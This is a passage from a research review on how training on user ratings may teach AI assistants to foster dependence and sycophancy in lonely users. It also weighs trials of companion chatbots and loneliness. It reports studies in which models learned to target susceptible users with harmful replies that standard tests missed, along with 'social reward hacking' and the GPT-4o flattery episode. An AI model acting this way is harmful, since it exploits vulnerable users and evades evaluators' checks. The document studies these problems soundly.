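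| ParetoUD | Every standard the user could come to hold must rate the result at least as high as doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

RLHF resembles final reward in that people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. It also resembles myopic reward in that training usually scores one reply at a time.

ParetoUD, the last notion in the table, looks the safest because it protects Daniel both as he is now and as he might become, but it can rule out both A and B. A is ruled out if Daniel, by his current standard, thinks he would be better off with no assistant. If, after two weeks with A, he would find B's encouragement so irritating that he would prefer silence, B is also ruled out and the assistant can do nothing.

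Carroll and colleagues review less demanding tests that some philosophers have proposed for attempts to influence people. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein accept a nudge if it leaves people better off by their own later judgement. A would pass this test, since Daniel ends up giving it a 9, and so would many kinds of manipulation. Richard Pettigrew's test requires people's approval both before and after, and A fails it if Daniel would have objected at the start.

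Pettigrew has also suggested that people deciding about their own lives should take a weighted average of what their different selves value. If Daniel's changed standard has weight w and his starting standard has weight 1 − w, the second week of A is worth 9w + 4(1 − w), which makes A's total 10 + 5w. If his changed self would score B as his starting self does, B's total is 12, and A is better when w is above 0.4. This makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose the weight.

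We can't derive the choice from the mathematics either. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He would hate the idea beforehand but be glad of the change afterwards. In another, an AI trainer can nag a tired woman named Diana off the couch. She doesn't want to be nagged but is glad of it once she is exercising. The two examples have exactly the same numbers, yet most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nag Diana. Whether Daniel is more like Bob or Diana depends on facts about loneliness and friendship that his scores don't include.

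### Why going back to the start is not enough

In the two-week example, the starting standard gives the more attractive answer, but that is not enough reason for a developer to build an assistant that simply serves people as they were before they used it. Daniel had already spent months alone when he opened the app, and loneliness may have shaped his starting standard. He still valued his colleague's company. If he had already given up on people, as one of the four men who click on A has, his starting standard might have favoured A in both weeks.

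An assistant that serves the starting standard could then keep him lonely. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In their example, a therapy chatbot is trained on the initial preferences of Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining it on his newer preferences might not help, because by then he may want what it has been giving him.

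Asking how Daniel's standard would have developed without the assistant doesn't solve the problem either. He might have spent another six months alone and come to expect even less. The most informative standard might be the one he would have after a year of good company, and Khader's definition of adaptive preferences relies on a similar comparison. But nobody can observe that standard while he is lonely, and a developer who guesses at it is choosing a privileged standard for him.

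### Two proposals for governing influence

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating the relationship between user and AI as part of what developers must align. Socioaffective alignment means making an AI serve human goals while taking into account how it and the user influence each other socially and emotionally. The corresponding failure is "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape what people want, and so gains longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of users' long-term wellbeing, even if nobody intended it to.

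The essay opens with a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot. He enjoyed talking to it more than to 99% of people and chatted for hours without a break, so he liked it and wanted it. Yet he described the experience as having his mind hacked. A person can therefore want and like something without endorsing the wish for it, and ratings would not have captured his objection.

The essay identifies three conflicts within a single person: between present and future wellbeing, between being open to influence and making one's own choices, and between AI company and human company. All three arise for Daniel. B may serve his future better than A, but it steers him away from what he asked for. The essay adds that loneliness often comes before strong attachment to an AI, which could start a cycle of people relying more on AI and less on each other. It recommends watching for such patterns and helping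 users notice them, but this doesn't show developers how to weigh one conflict against another.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further towards a rule. They hold that preferences have layers, from passing urges through practical goals and identity to lasting values, and that people partly form them by interacting with the world, including AI. An AI will therefore influence preferences whatever it does, and the task is to limit how. They would have it increase its best estimate of a person's wellbeing within five constraints:

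- It should not set the layers of a person's preferences against each other.
- The person should still approve of the course of events at the end.
- It should not change their preferences too much or too fast.
- It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

Some of these help in Daniel's case. In reply A, the assistant promises that it will always be there, which its developer can't guarantee. If Daniel believes this, his beliefs become less accurate, which counts against A whichever of his standards is used. B also does more to keep his options open, since A may lead him to lose his colleague's friendship before anyone knows whether he wanted it.

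Others help less. A policy that makes Daniel content with less can pass the test of final approval, because he judges it by the standard it gave him. The limit on changing preferences applies to good changes as well as bad ones. It might rule out A for making him indifferent to his colleague, but it could also stop B from reviving his interest in people if he were already indifferent.

That limit also needs a baseline, a course of events to compare the AI's influence with. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when a person's preferences already reflect structural harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. Long isolation may be another example. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor. For Daniel, the comparison might be with a good friend, who would keep him company tonight and also ask whether he had called his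 colleague. But a developer who picks that baseline has already judged, on grounds other than Daniel's ratings, that human company is good for him.

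## What ratings teach a model about lonely users

When Daniel clicks on reply A, his choice joins a large pool of comparisons, usually without any record that he is lonely. Its effect on the assistant depends on who else rated similar conversations and how often.

### One click among many

Suppose, with invented numbers, that lonely people make up 10% of an app's users but give 40% of the ratings on emotional conversations, because they have more of those conversations. On average, each lonely user then gives six times as many of these ratings as each other user. Suppose also that lonely users choose the reply that invites dependence, like A, 85% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 45% of the time.

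If the developer counts every rating equally, A wins 61% of comparisons:

0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.61

If the developer counts every person equally, it wins 49%:

0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.45 = 0.49

The Bradley–Terry formula turns 61% into a score gap of 0.45, and 49% into a gap of −0.04. So either A or B can score higher on the same clicks, depending on how the developer counts them.

Training then exaggerates the difference. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, and the penalty weight β is 0.1. A gap of 0.45 multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.45/0.1), or about 90, so the trained assistant gives A about 99% of the time, even though B won 39% of the ratings. With β at 1, the assistant would have given A 61% of the time, the same as A's share of the ratings.

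| Whose ratings the scores reflect | Share choosing A | Score gap | How often the trained assistant gives A (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings, counted equally | 61% | 0.45 | 99% |
| All people, counted equally | 49% | −0.04 | 40% |
| Lonely users only | 85% | 1.73 | Almost always |
| Other users only | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |

Counting by person only changes whose taste matters most, even though it sounds fairer. Daniel would get B more often because people who aren't lonely slightly prefer it, and their preference isn't evidence that B is better for him.

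*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the same mechanism for sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief. The paper shows how a bias in raters' choices can pass into the scores, and how training then amplifies it. Training would have nothing to amplify if the starting model never agreed with false beliefs, but a low rate is not much protection. In the example above, if the starting model gave A only 1% of the time, the gap of 0.45 would still raise A's share to 47%.

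They also measured how common such biases are in publicly available preference models. For each factual question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring of many replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. The preference models therefore scored correction higher on most questions, but a developer who looked only at the overall average would have missed the large minority where they scored agreement higher.

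Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the scores that stops training from increasing agreement. In the invented example, the change is to subtract 0.45 from A's score, which would keep A's share at 50%. But to apply this to lonely users, a developer would need a reliable way to detect replies that invite dependence, and would already have to believe that those replies are bad for people.

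### Hidden and visible loneliness

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but that the preference model never sees, such as whether the rater is lonely. They prove that the usual method then ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule based on how often raters prefer a reply to the alternatives. This rule ignores how much is at stake for each rater. In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions assistant has mostly well-off users, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly but does much more harm to the students who need it.

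The poorer students in that example know what they need, but the majority outvotes them. Lonely users, by contrast, rate so often that they may outvote everyone else, and all users would then get a reply that isn't good for the lonely ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a preference model that predicts a range of possible scores for each reply. A wide range suggests that raters disagree for some reason missing from the data. They trained such a model on ratings that mixed two standards, helpfulness and harmlessness, and used it to detect where the two conflicted. The same method might also show that raters are divided over A, but not which raters were right about what was good for themselves.

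Some messages, though, reveal that the user is lonely. If Daniel writes that he hasn't spoken to anyone since Sunday, the preference model can learn separate scores for replies to messages like his. Most people who send such messages are lonely, so the scores reflect lonely users' choices, as in the third row of the table. The assistant then gives A to lonely users almost every time and to other users only 12% of the time. Counting by person would hardly change this, because nearly everyone who rates those replies is lonely.

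Training on user ratings can teach a model to treat a small group of users differently, even when the group is too small to affect the average. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which language models were trained on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users would reward harmful replies, the models learned to recognise those users from the conversation and gave them harmful replies, while treating the others appropriately. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. Additional safety training and filtering helped in some settings, but sometimes only made the harmful behaviour subtler. Because the researchers designed the 2% to be susceptible, the experiment doesn't show that lonely people are such a group, or that any assistant in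 use treats them this way.

Whether the person rating a reply also wrote the message probably matters too. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias towards agreement is strongest when the same person does both, because people favour replies that match what they already believe. Something similar could happen with a wish for a partner. A paid labeller who reads Daniel's message isn't facing his lonely evening, so they may misjudge what he needs but are less likely to choose A out of craving.

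### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A GPT-4o update from OpenAI shows what can happen when a developer gives users' ratings more influence. The company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

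Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have been the only cause of the problem. The same update changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company did not isolate the effect of the ratings or say whether lonely users fared worse than others.

Ratings also contributed to the decision to release the model. OpenAI had tested it on a small number of users, with good results, looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the user results. If people like being flattered, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in a test of whether they like the model.

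*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and promises to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help if people tire of flattery, but less so if Daniel's standards change to fit what the assistant gives him, because he might then be satisfied for years.

### Flattery, approval and making amends

OpenAI's account doesn't show whether the people who liked the flattery were worse off for it. Experiments provide better evidence, because researchers can decide at random who gets flattered. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

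People who got the endorsing chatbot rated its replies about 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. If Daniel had fallen out with his colleague, the reply he liked better might have made him less likely to make up with her.

Endorsement, rather than a friendly tone, seems to have been the cause. In another experiment, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that was either warm and informal or neutral and machine-like. Endorsement made a significant difference to how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, but style did not. A developer could therefore make replies less sycophantic without making them cold, as in reply B.

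The comparison in the live chats was extreme. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint of the same title that they told the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in ratings may come from people disliking condemnation, and some of the difference in willingness to apologise may come from condemnation making people more willing. Nobody knew who had been at fault in those conflicts, so some participants may have been correct to feel more in the right. The "dependence" in the title mostly refers to participants saying after one session that they intended to come back, which is weak evidence of dependence.

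### What Claude's users approve of

Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations instead, 1.5 million of them, from one week in December 2025. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom shows this directly. The researchers therefore used Claude models to judge whether each conversation had the potential for three forms of disempowerment:

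- **Reality distortion:** the assistant may lead the user to believe something false, for example by confirming that a government agency is watching them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user leaves a moral judgement to the assistant, for example by asking whether a partner is toxic and accepting the verdict.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over a personal decision or action, for example by sending a romantic message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

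Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average interaction, for each of the three forms.

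The results differed when the transcript contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still approved more than average. Those who had made judgements or taken actions that weren't really their own approved much less, often after expressing regret. Some had sent a message the assistant wrote and felt at once that it didn't sound like them. Ratings can therefore reflect harm that people notice. Daniel might never notice that he is losing touch with a colleague, because it happens gradually and he has no single message to regret.

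These data can't show that disempowerment caused the approval. Each rating covers a whole conversation, the users didn't see what else the assistant might have said, and people who bother to rate may differ from those who don't. The classifications also concern influence and delegation, not loneliness. Even so, if users had noticed and disliked this kind of influence, they would probably have given lower ratings.

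### A preference model that did not follow the users

In a simple account of how these findings relate to training, users approve of replies that may be bad for them, the preference model learns to score those replies highly, and the assistant learns to give them. Sharma and colleagues checked the second step by testing a preference model directly.

The researchers had a Claude model write 3,600 conversations ending with a message that might draw a disempowering reply, such as a request to be told what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to draw one. For each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies, and another Claude model judged which of them supported disempowerment. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. Raising N gives the preference model more influence, much as lowering β does in training.

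With a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, the share of disempowering replies changed little as N grew. It would have risen if the model had favoured such replies and fallen if the model had opposed them.

This weakens the simple story because the users' approval did not produce a strong preference in the model. Developers decide whose ratings to use, how to instruct the raters and what other data to add, so a high rate of thumbs-up doesn't by itself show that an assistant's training rewards the behaviour. The first premise of the argument about Daniel, that training makes an assistant more likely to give the kinds of reply people rate highly, holds only for the ratings a developer trains on, and only to the extent that other signals don't outweigh them. The GPT-4o update fits this, since OpenAI thinks the trouble came partly from weakening another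 signal.

The result is only mildly reassuring. A preference model that is neutral about disempowering replies won't train them out of an assistant that already gives them. It may also be neutral only on average. In the invented example, approval was 49% overall, but 85% among lonely users and 45% among the rest. Sharma and colleagues include several cases in which the preference model scored the disempowering reply higher. None of the three forms of disempowerment matches Daniel's request for a partner, so a preference model could be neutral on these prompts and still favour A.

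Such replies are also hard to classify. In one printed case, an overwhelmed user with a report due at five hasn't eaten by one o'clock, and later asks the assistant to "just decide". Both replies advise eating first, then returning to the report. The one that gives plain orders is classified as supporting disempowerment and scores 0.838, while the one that hands the decision back scores −0.139. A tired, hungry person may be right to prefer the orders. The researchers add that their automatic judge was noisy and sometimes classified similar replies differently. So even a preference model that clearly favoured "disempowering" replies would not always be favouring bad ones.

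### Attached users and users without support

Sharma and colleagues analyzed attachment and reliance on the assistant separately, treating both as conditions that may make disempowerment more likely, not as forms of it. Their analysis of attachment covers 4,150 conversations in which it was moderate or severe. Users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, but also commonly as a romantic partner. The great majority were attached to the assistant itself, not to a character they had made up. In one group of severe cases, people kept files of names, anniversaries and shared history so that they could continue the relationship in a new conversation. More than half of that group described the relationship as real, not role-play.

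Conversations in which users were more attached to the AI tended to have more potential for disempowerment. Among conversations with such potential, attachment and treating the AI as an authority were the two factors most strongly linked to signs of actual harm. This doesn't show that attachment causes harm, since people in a crisis may be more likely both to become attached and to act on bad advice.

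The researchers also estimated how much human support people had, using 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance. Most of these users had partial support, with some people to turn to and the AI filling the gaps. Support had collapsed in about 25% of the conversations. A smaller share had robust support, so people can rely heavily on an assistant without being isolated.

Daniel would probably fall into the partial group, because he has a colleague he could call. The collapsed group is harder to interpret because it includes both people whose friends and family are absent or estranged and people who explicitly reject support. Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations one at a time, so they couldn't tell whether people lost their support before or after coming to rely on Claude.

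They did find that signs of vulnerability became much more common in the rated interactions between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have become more willing to disclose their troubles, or vulnerable people may have made up a growing share of the people who rate. If the second explanation is right, the 40% in the invented example could rise each year, and the scores would shift further towards A even if nobody's taste changed.

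### Fifty-two Replika users

None of these studies compares how much people like an AI companion with how their lives go over several weeks. *Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, does this for 52 people who used the companion app Replika during a 21-day randomised trial run by other researchers. It finds no correlation between preference and wellbeing.

The thesis analyses 36,027 conversation turns, using 16 codes for the chatbot's messages and 28 for the users'. People who liked the chatbot more tended to describe it in closer terms and praise it, but they also expressed more distress, more negative thoughts about themselves and more repetitive negative thinking. Largely different signs of distress were associated with worsening self-esteem, social health and loneliness. Liking the chatbot could therefore be associated with distress without indicating whether the person was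 getting better or worse.

The study has nearly 700 turns per person, which give a lot of detail about how each one talks, but only 52 people whose wellbeing can be compared. With so few people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.27 to 0.27. The study is therefore decent evidence against a strong link between preference and wellbeing, but it can't rule out a modest one in either direction. Results for individual codes need even more caution, because testing 44 of them against a single outcome at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two apparent links by chance.

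The thesis also tested a possible check on ratings by applying an evaluation based on OpenAI's Model Spec to 32 hand-picked Replika replies from days when participants had disclosed a crisis. The evaluation reliably caught serious failures to respond to the crisis, but was inconsistent about milder distress and almost never flagged sycophancy. The sample is too small to estimate how often such an evaluation fails, but the results suggest that written principles can miss some of the same problems as ratings.

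A zero correlation across people would not show whether Daniel's choice of A is evidence of what is good for him. The thesis compares people who liked Replika more with people who liked it less, whereas RLHF compares two replies to the same person. Lonely users might like a companion most because they have the most to gain from it, and still end the month worse off than users who were never lonely. To find out whether the replies they prefer are better for them, researchers would have to assign similar people to different kinds of reply and follow them over time.

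## Whether AI company leaves lonely people better off

The ideal experiment would take lonely people who ask an assistant to be their partner, give half of them replies like A and half replies like B, and compare the two groups a year later. So far, researchers have run simpler studies that compare AI company with silence, videos, word games, a diary, a stranger or two weeks without AI. A single chat usually makes people feel less lonely briefly. Over several weeks, AI company seems to make little difference to their loneliness, and people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely.

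### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence that AI relieves loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a working paper that later appeared in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. In one experiment, online workers reported how lonely they felt at that moment, spent 15 minutes in one of several ways, and then reported again.

| How people spent the 15 minutes | People | Loneliness before (out of 100) | Loneliness after |
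|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI companion and the human partner each reduced loneliness by about 7 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation. But groups of about 50 are too small to show that the two work equally well, and the human partner was a stranger typing for pay rather than a friend. The researchers also excluded about half of their recruits, who had failed a comprehension check, though the results held when they included most of them.

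A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, tested what causes the relief. The researchers gave the same language model three sets of instructions. It reduced loneliness by 8.7 points when told to act as a caring companion, and by 2.1 points when told to act as a formal, unemotional assistant. When it was told to help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion, loneliness didn't change. People felt much more "heard" by the companion than by the assistant (71 against 25 out of 100), and this seemed to explain most of the difference in relief. A warm manner matters a good deal in the first 15 minutes, but Kirk and colleagues found that it made no measurable difference to people's health over a month.

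De Freitas and colleagues also had people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Each chat reduced loneliness by an average of 5.9 points. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week, but about as fast in a group that only filled in the questionnaire. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas calls the relief acute rather than durable because it doesn't build up from one session to the next.

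### Two to four weeks of company

Longer trials usually measure how lonely people are in general rather than how they feel just after a chat. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which covers belonging and satisfaction with relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. A large benefit or harm is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

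One difference was that, after one week and again after two, Replika users were more likely to say they wanted someone to talk to, support or company, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale against 1.5 for the word-game players. The gap had gone by the end. Talking to Replika may have made people want company, which would be good for Daniel if it led him to ring his colleague. Or it may have left them wanting something Replika couldn't provide.

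Guingrich and Graziano also asked people whether the chatbot had helped or harmed their relationships with friends and family. The more humanlike people thought it was, the more they said it had helped, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.71. But those who saw it as more humanlike did not score significantly higher or lower on social health. A developer who asked users whether an assistant had improved their social lives might therefore learn mostly how humanlike they found the assistant.

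In the trial behind Li's (2025) thesis, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a short journal entry each day. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students who texted another student were less lonely afterwards. Texting Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing a one-sentence journal entry, although students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing.

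Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Li suspects that students talking to Sam missed being able to give something back. That would fit Nussbaum's account of affiliation, much of which is about caring for others. It would also be a problem for training on ratings. Someone comparing single messages might well prefer Sam's, because they are more caring than a busy student's, even though the benefit would come from having somebody to be kind to. But the human pairs had already met and may have been looking forward to having a friend on campus, so reciprocity is only one possible explanation.

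The largest of these trials can't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one, because every participant used one. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 adults who were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Either change could have come from something other than the chatbot, such as the holidays.

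The assigned conditions made little difference. In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who used voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely, on a scale from 1 to 4, than people who used text. That is about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and the advantage disappeared with heavy use. Another abstract of the study, titled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the conditions. How much people chose to use the chatbot mattered more. Those who spent more time on it each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores.

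### People who choose to use more

That last result is hard to interpret because nobody assigned people to heavy use. Adjusting for how lonely they were at the start helps, but it can't account for what happens later. If a woman's boyfriend leaves her in the second week, she may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, and it will look as if the chatbot made her lonelier.

Following people for longer gives some idea of which change comes first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. In *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Hedrih (2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants took part in all four surveys, and that 26–30% used chatbots socially at any one time. People who felt more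 emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after the increase.

The second of these findings rests on a single question about isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, less connected people still turned to chatbots more, but using chatbots no longer predicted a significant loss of connection. Their data are therefore better evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots than that chatbots make them lonely. Folk told 404 Media not to call the pattern a spiral, since other changes in someone's life could cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

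Heavy use may also be linked to different outcomes in different people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey in *Nature Human Behaviour* of 1,131 people who used Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. Among people with small social networks, heavy use was linked to lower wellbeing, especially if they used the app mainly for company, although heavier users had at first seemed to be doing better. This could be because companions harm people who have few relationships to lose, or because the unhappiest isolated people use companions most.

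Developers who ask users for their main reason for using a chatbot may undercount those who want company. In the survey, fewer than 12% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but just over half described the chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Some participants also donated chat sessions, and more than 80% of those sessions were mainly about emotional and social support.

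In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), the same research group, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Most of the others had left the website where the researchers recruited them. At the second survey, heavy chatbot users spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. How heavily people had used chatbots a year earlier did not directly predict their wellbeing once the researchers controlled for current use and earlier wellbeing.

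Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI company displaces human company. But they measured time with other people only in the second survey, so that part of their argument relies on data from a single point in time. A man whose friends had moved away during the year would also see fewer people, use the chatbot more and feel worse. The estimated effect is also tiny. People who used chatbots one standard deviation more spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and one standard deviation more time with others was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a wellbeing loss of about 0.02 standard deviations through missed company.

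### Two weeks without AI

Taking AI away from people at random avoids the bias that comes from comparing those who choose to use it with those who don't. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices.

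Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03). Two weeks after they were free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16 (p = 0.02). Both effects are small, since a change of 0.10 would move someone of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The second estimate comes from only 442 people, so it is not good evidence that the effect grew. People in the two-week group also said they were still using AI less at that point, although the usage records that some of them shared showed no clear difference.

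The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, without working any less. Their mood and general psychological wellbeing did not measurably change. When Zhao and colleagues asked them how their social lives had been, about 42% described an improvement, another 42% little or no change, and 9% a worse or mixed experience.

Hardly any of this concerned AI companionship. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and only about 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some people had lost the habit of asking others for help because they asked AI instead. When they went without AI, they asked relatives for recipes and brainstormed with colleagues. Daniel's assistant could reduce his contact with his colleague in the same way, by answering questions about the photocopier that he would otherwise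 have asked her, and training it to give reply B instead of A would not prevent that.

These results warrant caution. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks or one day, and some may have expected to feel better. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), though the estimates were similar when the researchers corrected for this. Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people who would give up AI for \$40 a week. This excluded anyone who valued it more, probably including many people who think of an assistant as their partner.

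### What AI company is compared with

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they compare AI company with different things. The table shows the main comparisons.

| AI company compared with | Length | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 15 minutes | Loneliness fell with AI and rose without it | De Freitas and colleagues |
| Texting a stranger once | 15 minutes | Similar falls in loneliness | De Freitas and colleagues |
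| Texting the same student every day | Two weeks | The human partner reduced loneliness more | Li |
| A one-sentence diary | Two weeks | No advantage for AI in loneliness | Li |
| Word games | Three weeks | No significant difference in loneliness | Guingrich and Graziano |
| A cooler, more formal AI | Four weeks | No measurable difference in emotional or social health | Kirk and colleagues |
| Giving up AI, mostly used for work | Two weeks | Slightly less loneliness without AI | Zhao and colleagues |

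The right comparison for Daniel is whatever he would do if the assistant didn't act as his partner. In most of these studies, researchers chose the alternative for the participants. Li's trial paired each student with someone who would text every day. An app that declines to flirt doesn't provide such a person. The trial is therefore good evidence for a service that introduces lonely students to each other, but weaker evidence for withholding the chatbot from students who have no such service. Silence is a worse alternative than most people have, since they can at least watch television.

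Zhao and colleagues took the assistant away and let people replace it however they liked. This comes closest to what a developer needs to know, because Daniel would also decide for himself how to spend the evening. But their participants were giving up a work tool, and most of them had someone to turn to.

The studies also measure different kinds of loneliness. Suppose Daniel's loneliness is 50 out of 100 when he gets home, and a chat lowers it to 43 until he falls asleep. A researcher who asks him right after the chat will record a 7-point benefit, while one who asks the next afternoon will record none. Suppose the chats also lead him to see people a little less, so that his usual level rises by one point a month. After seven months he comes home at 57, and the chat lowers that to 50, the level he used to come home at. He still gets 7 points of relief every night, so he may rate the assistant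 as highly as ever.

A user can feel close to an AI without being much less lonely overall. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who talked to AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a useful object to those with an intimate bond. People in the closer groups were much more likely to say that the relationship met their need for care and belonging, but their general loneliness differed only slightly from that of the other groups. A single survey can't show whether lonelier people sought closer bonds and then got some relief from them.

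The chatbot in a trial may be a reasonable substitute for a commercial one. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a plain chatbot once a week. By the third week, their view of it had begun to resemble their view of their own companion. But most trials give chatbots to people who never asked for one, and someone with no interest in AI company is a poor guide to how it would affect Daniel. He might gain more from it because he wants it, or lose more because he keeps coming back.

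Averages can hide such differences. Suppose that a tenth of the people in a trial are severely isolated, and that AI company makes them less lonely by 0.5 standard deviations but makes everyone else lonelier by 0.05. The average change is

0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.005

and the researchers would report that AI company has no effect. To detect the isolated people's benefit reliably, they would need about 63 such people in each group, and so about 1,260 participants if they recruited from the general population. It would be easier to recruit isolated people in the first place.

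### People with nobody to turn to

None of the trials specifically recruited isolated people. Participants in De Freitas and colleagues' first experiment began with average loneliness scores between 32 and 43 out of 100. About six in ten of Guingrich and Graziano's participants were married, dating or living with a partner. Li's students had recently moved and may well have been lonely, but they had thousands of possible friends within walking distance. The psychologist Elizabeth Dunn, senior author of that study, makes this point in the UBC Psychology release and suggests that companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

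It is reasonable to guess that AI company would help the ninety-year-old woman whose friends have died, because she has little human company for it to replace. In the 15-minute experiment, neither doing nothing nor watching YouTube significantly relieved loneliness. If a chat gave her the usual relief every evening, she would gain a real benefit and lose little.

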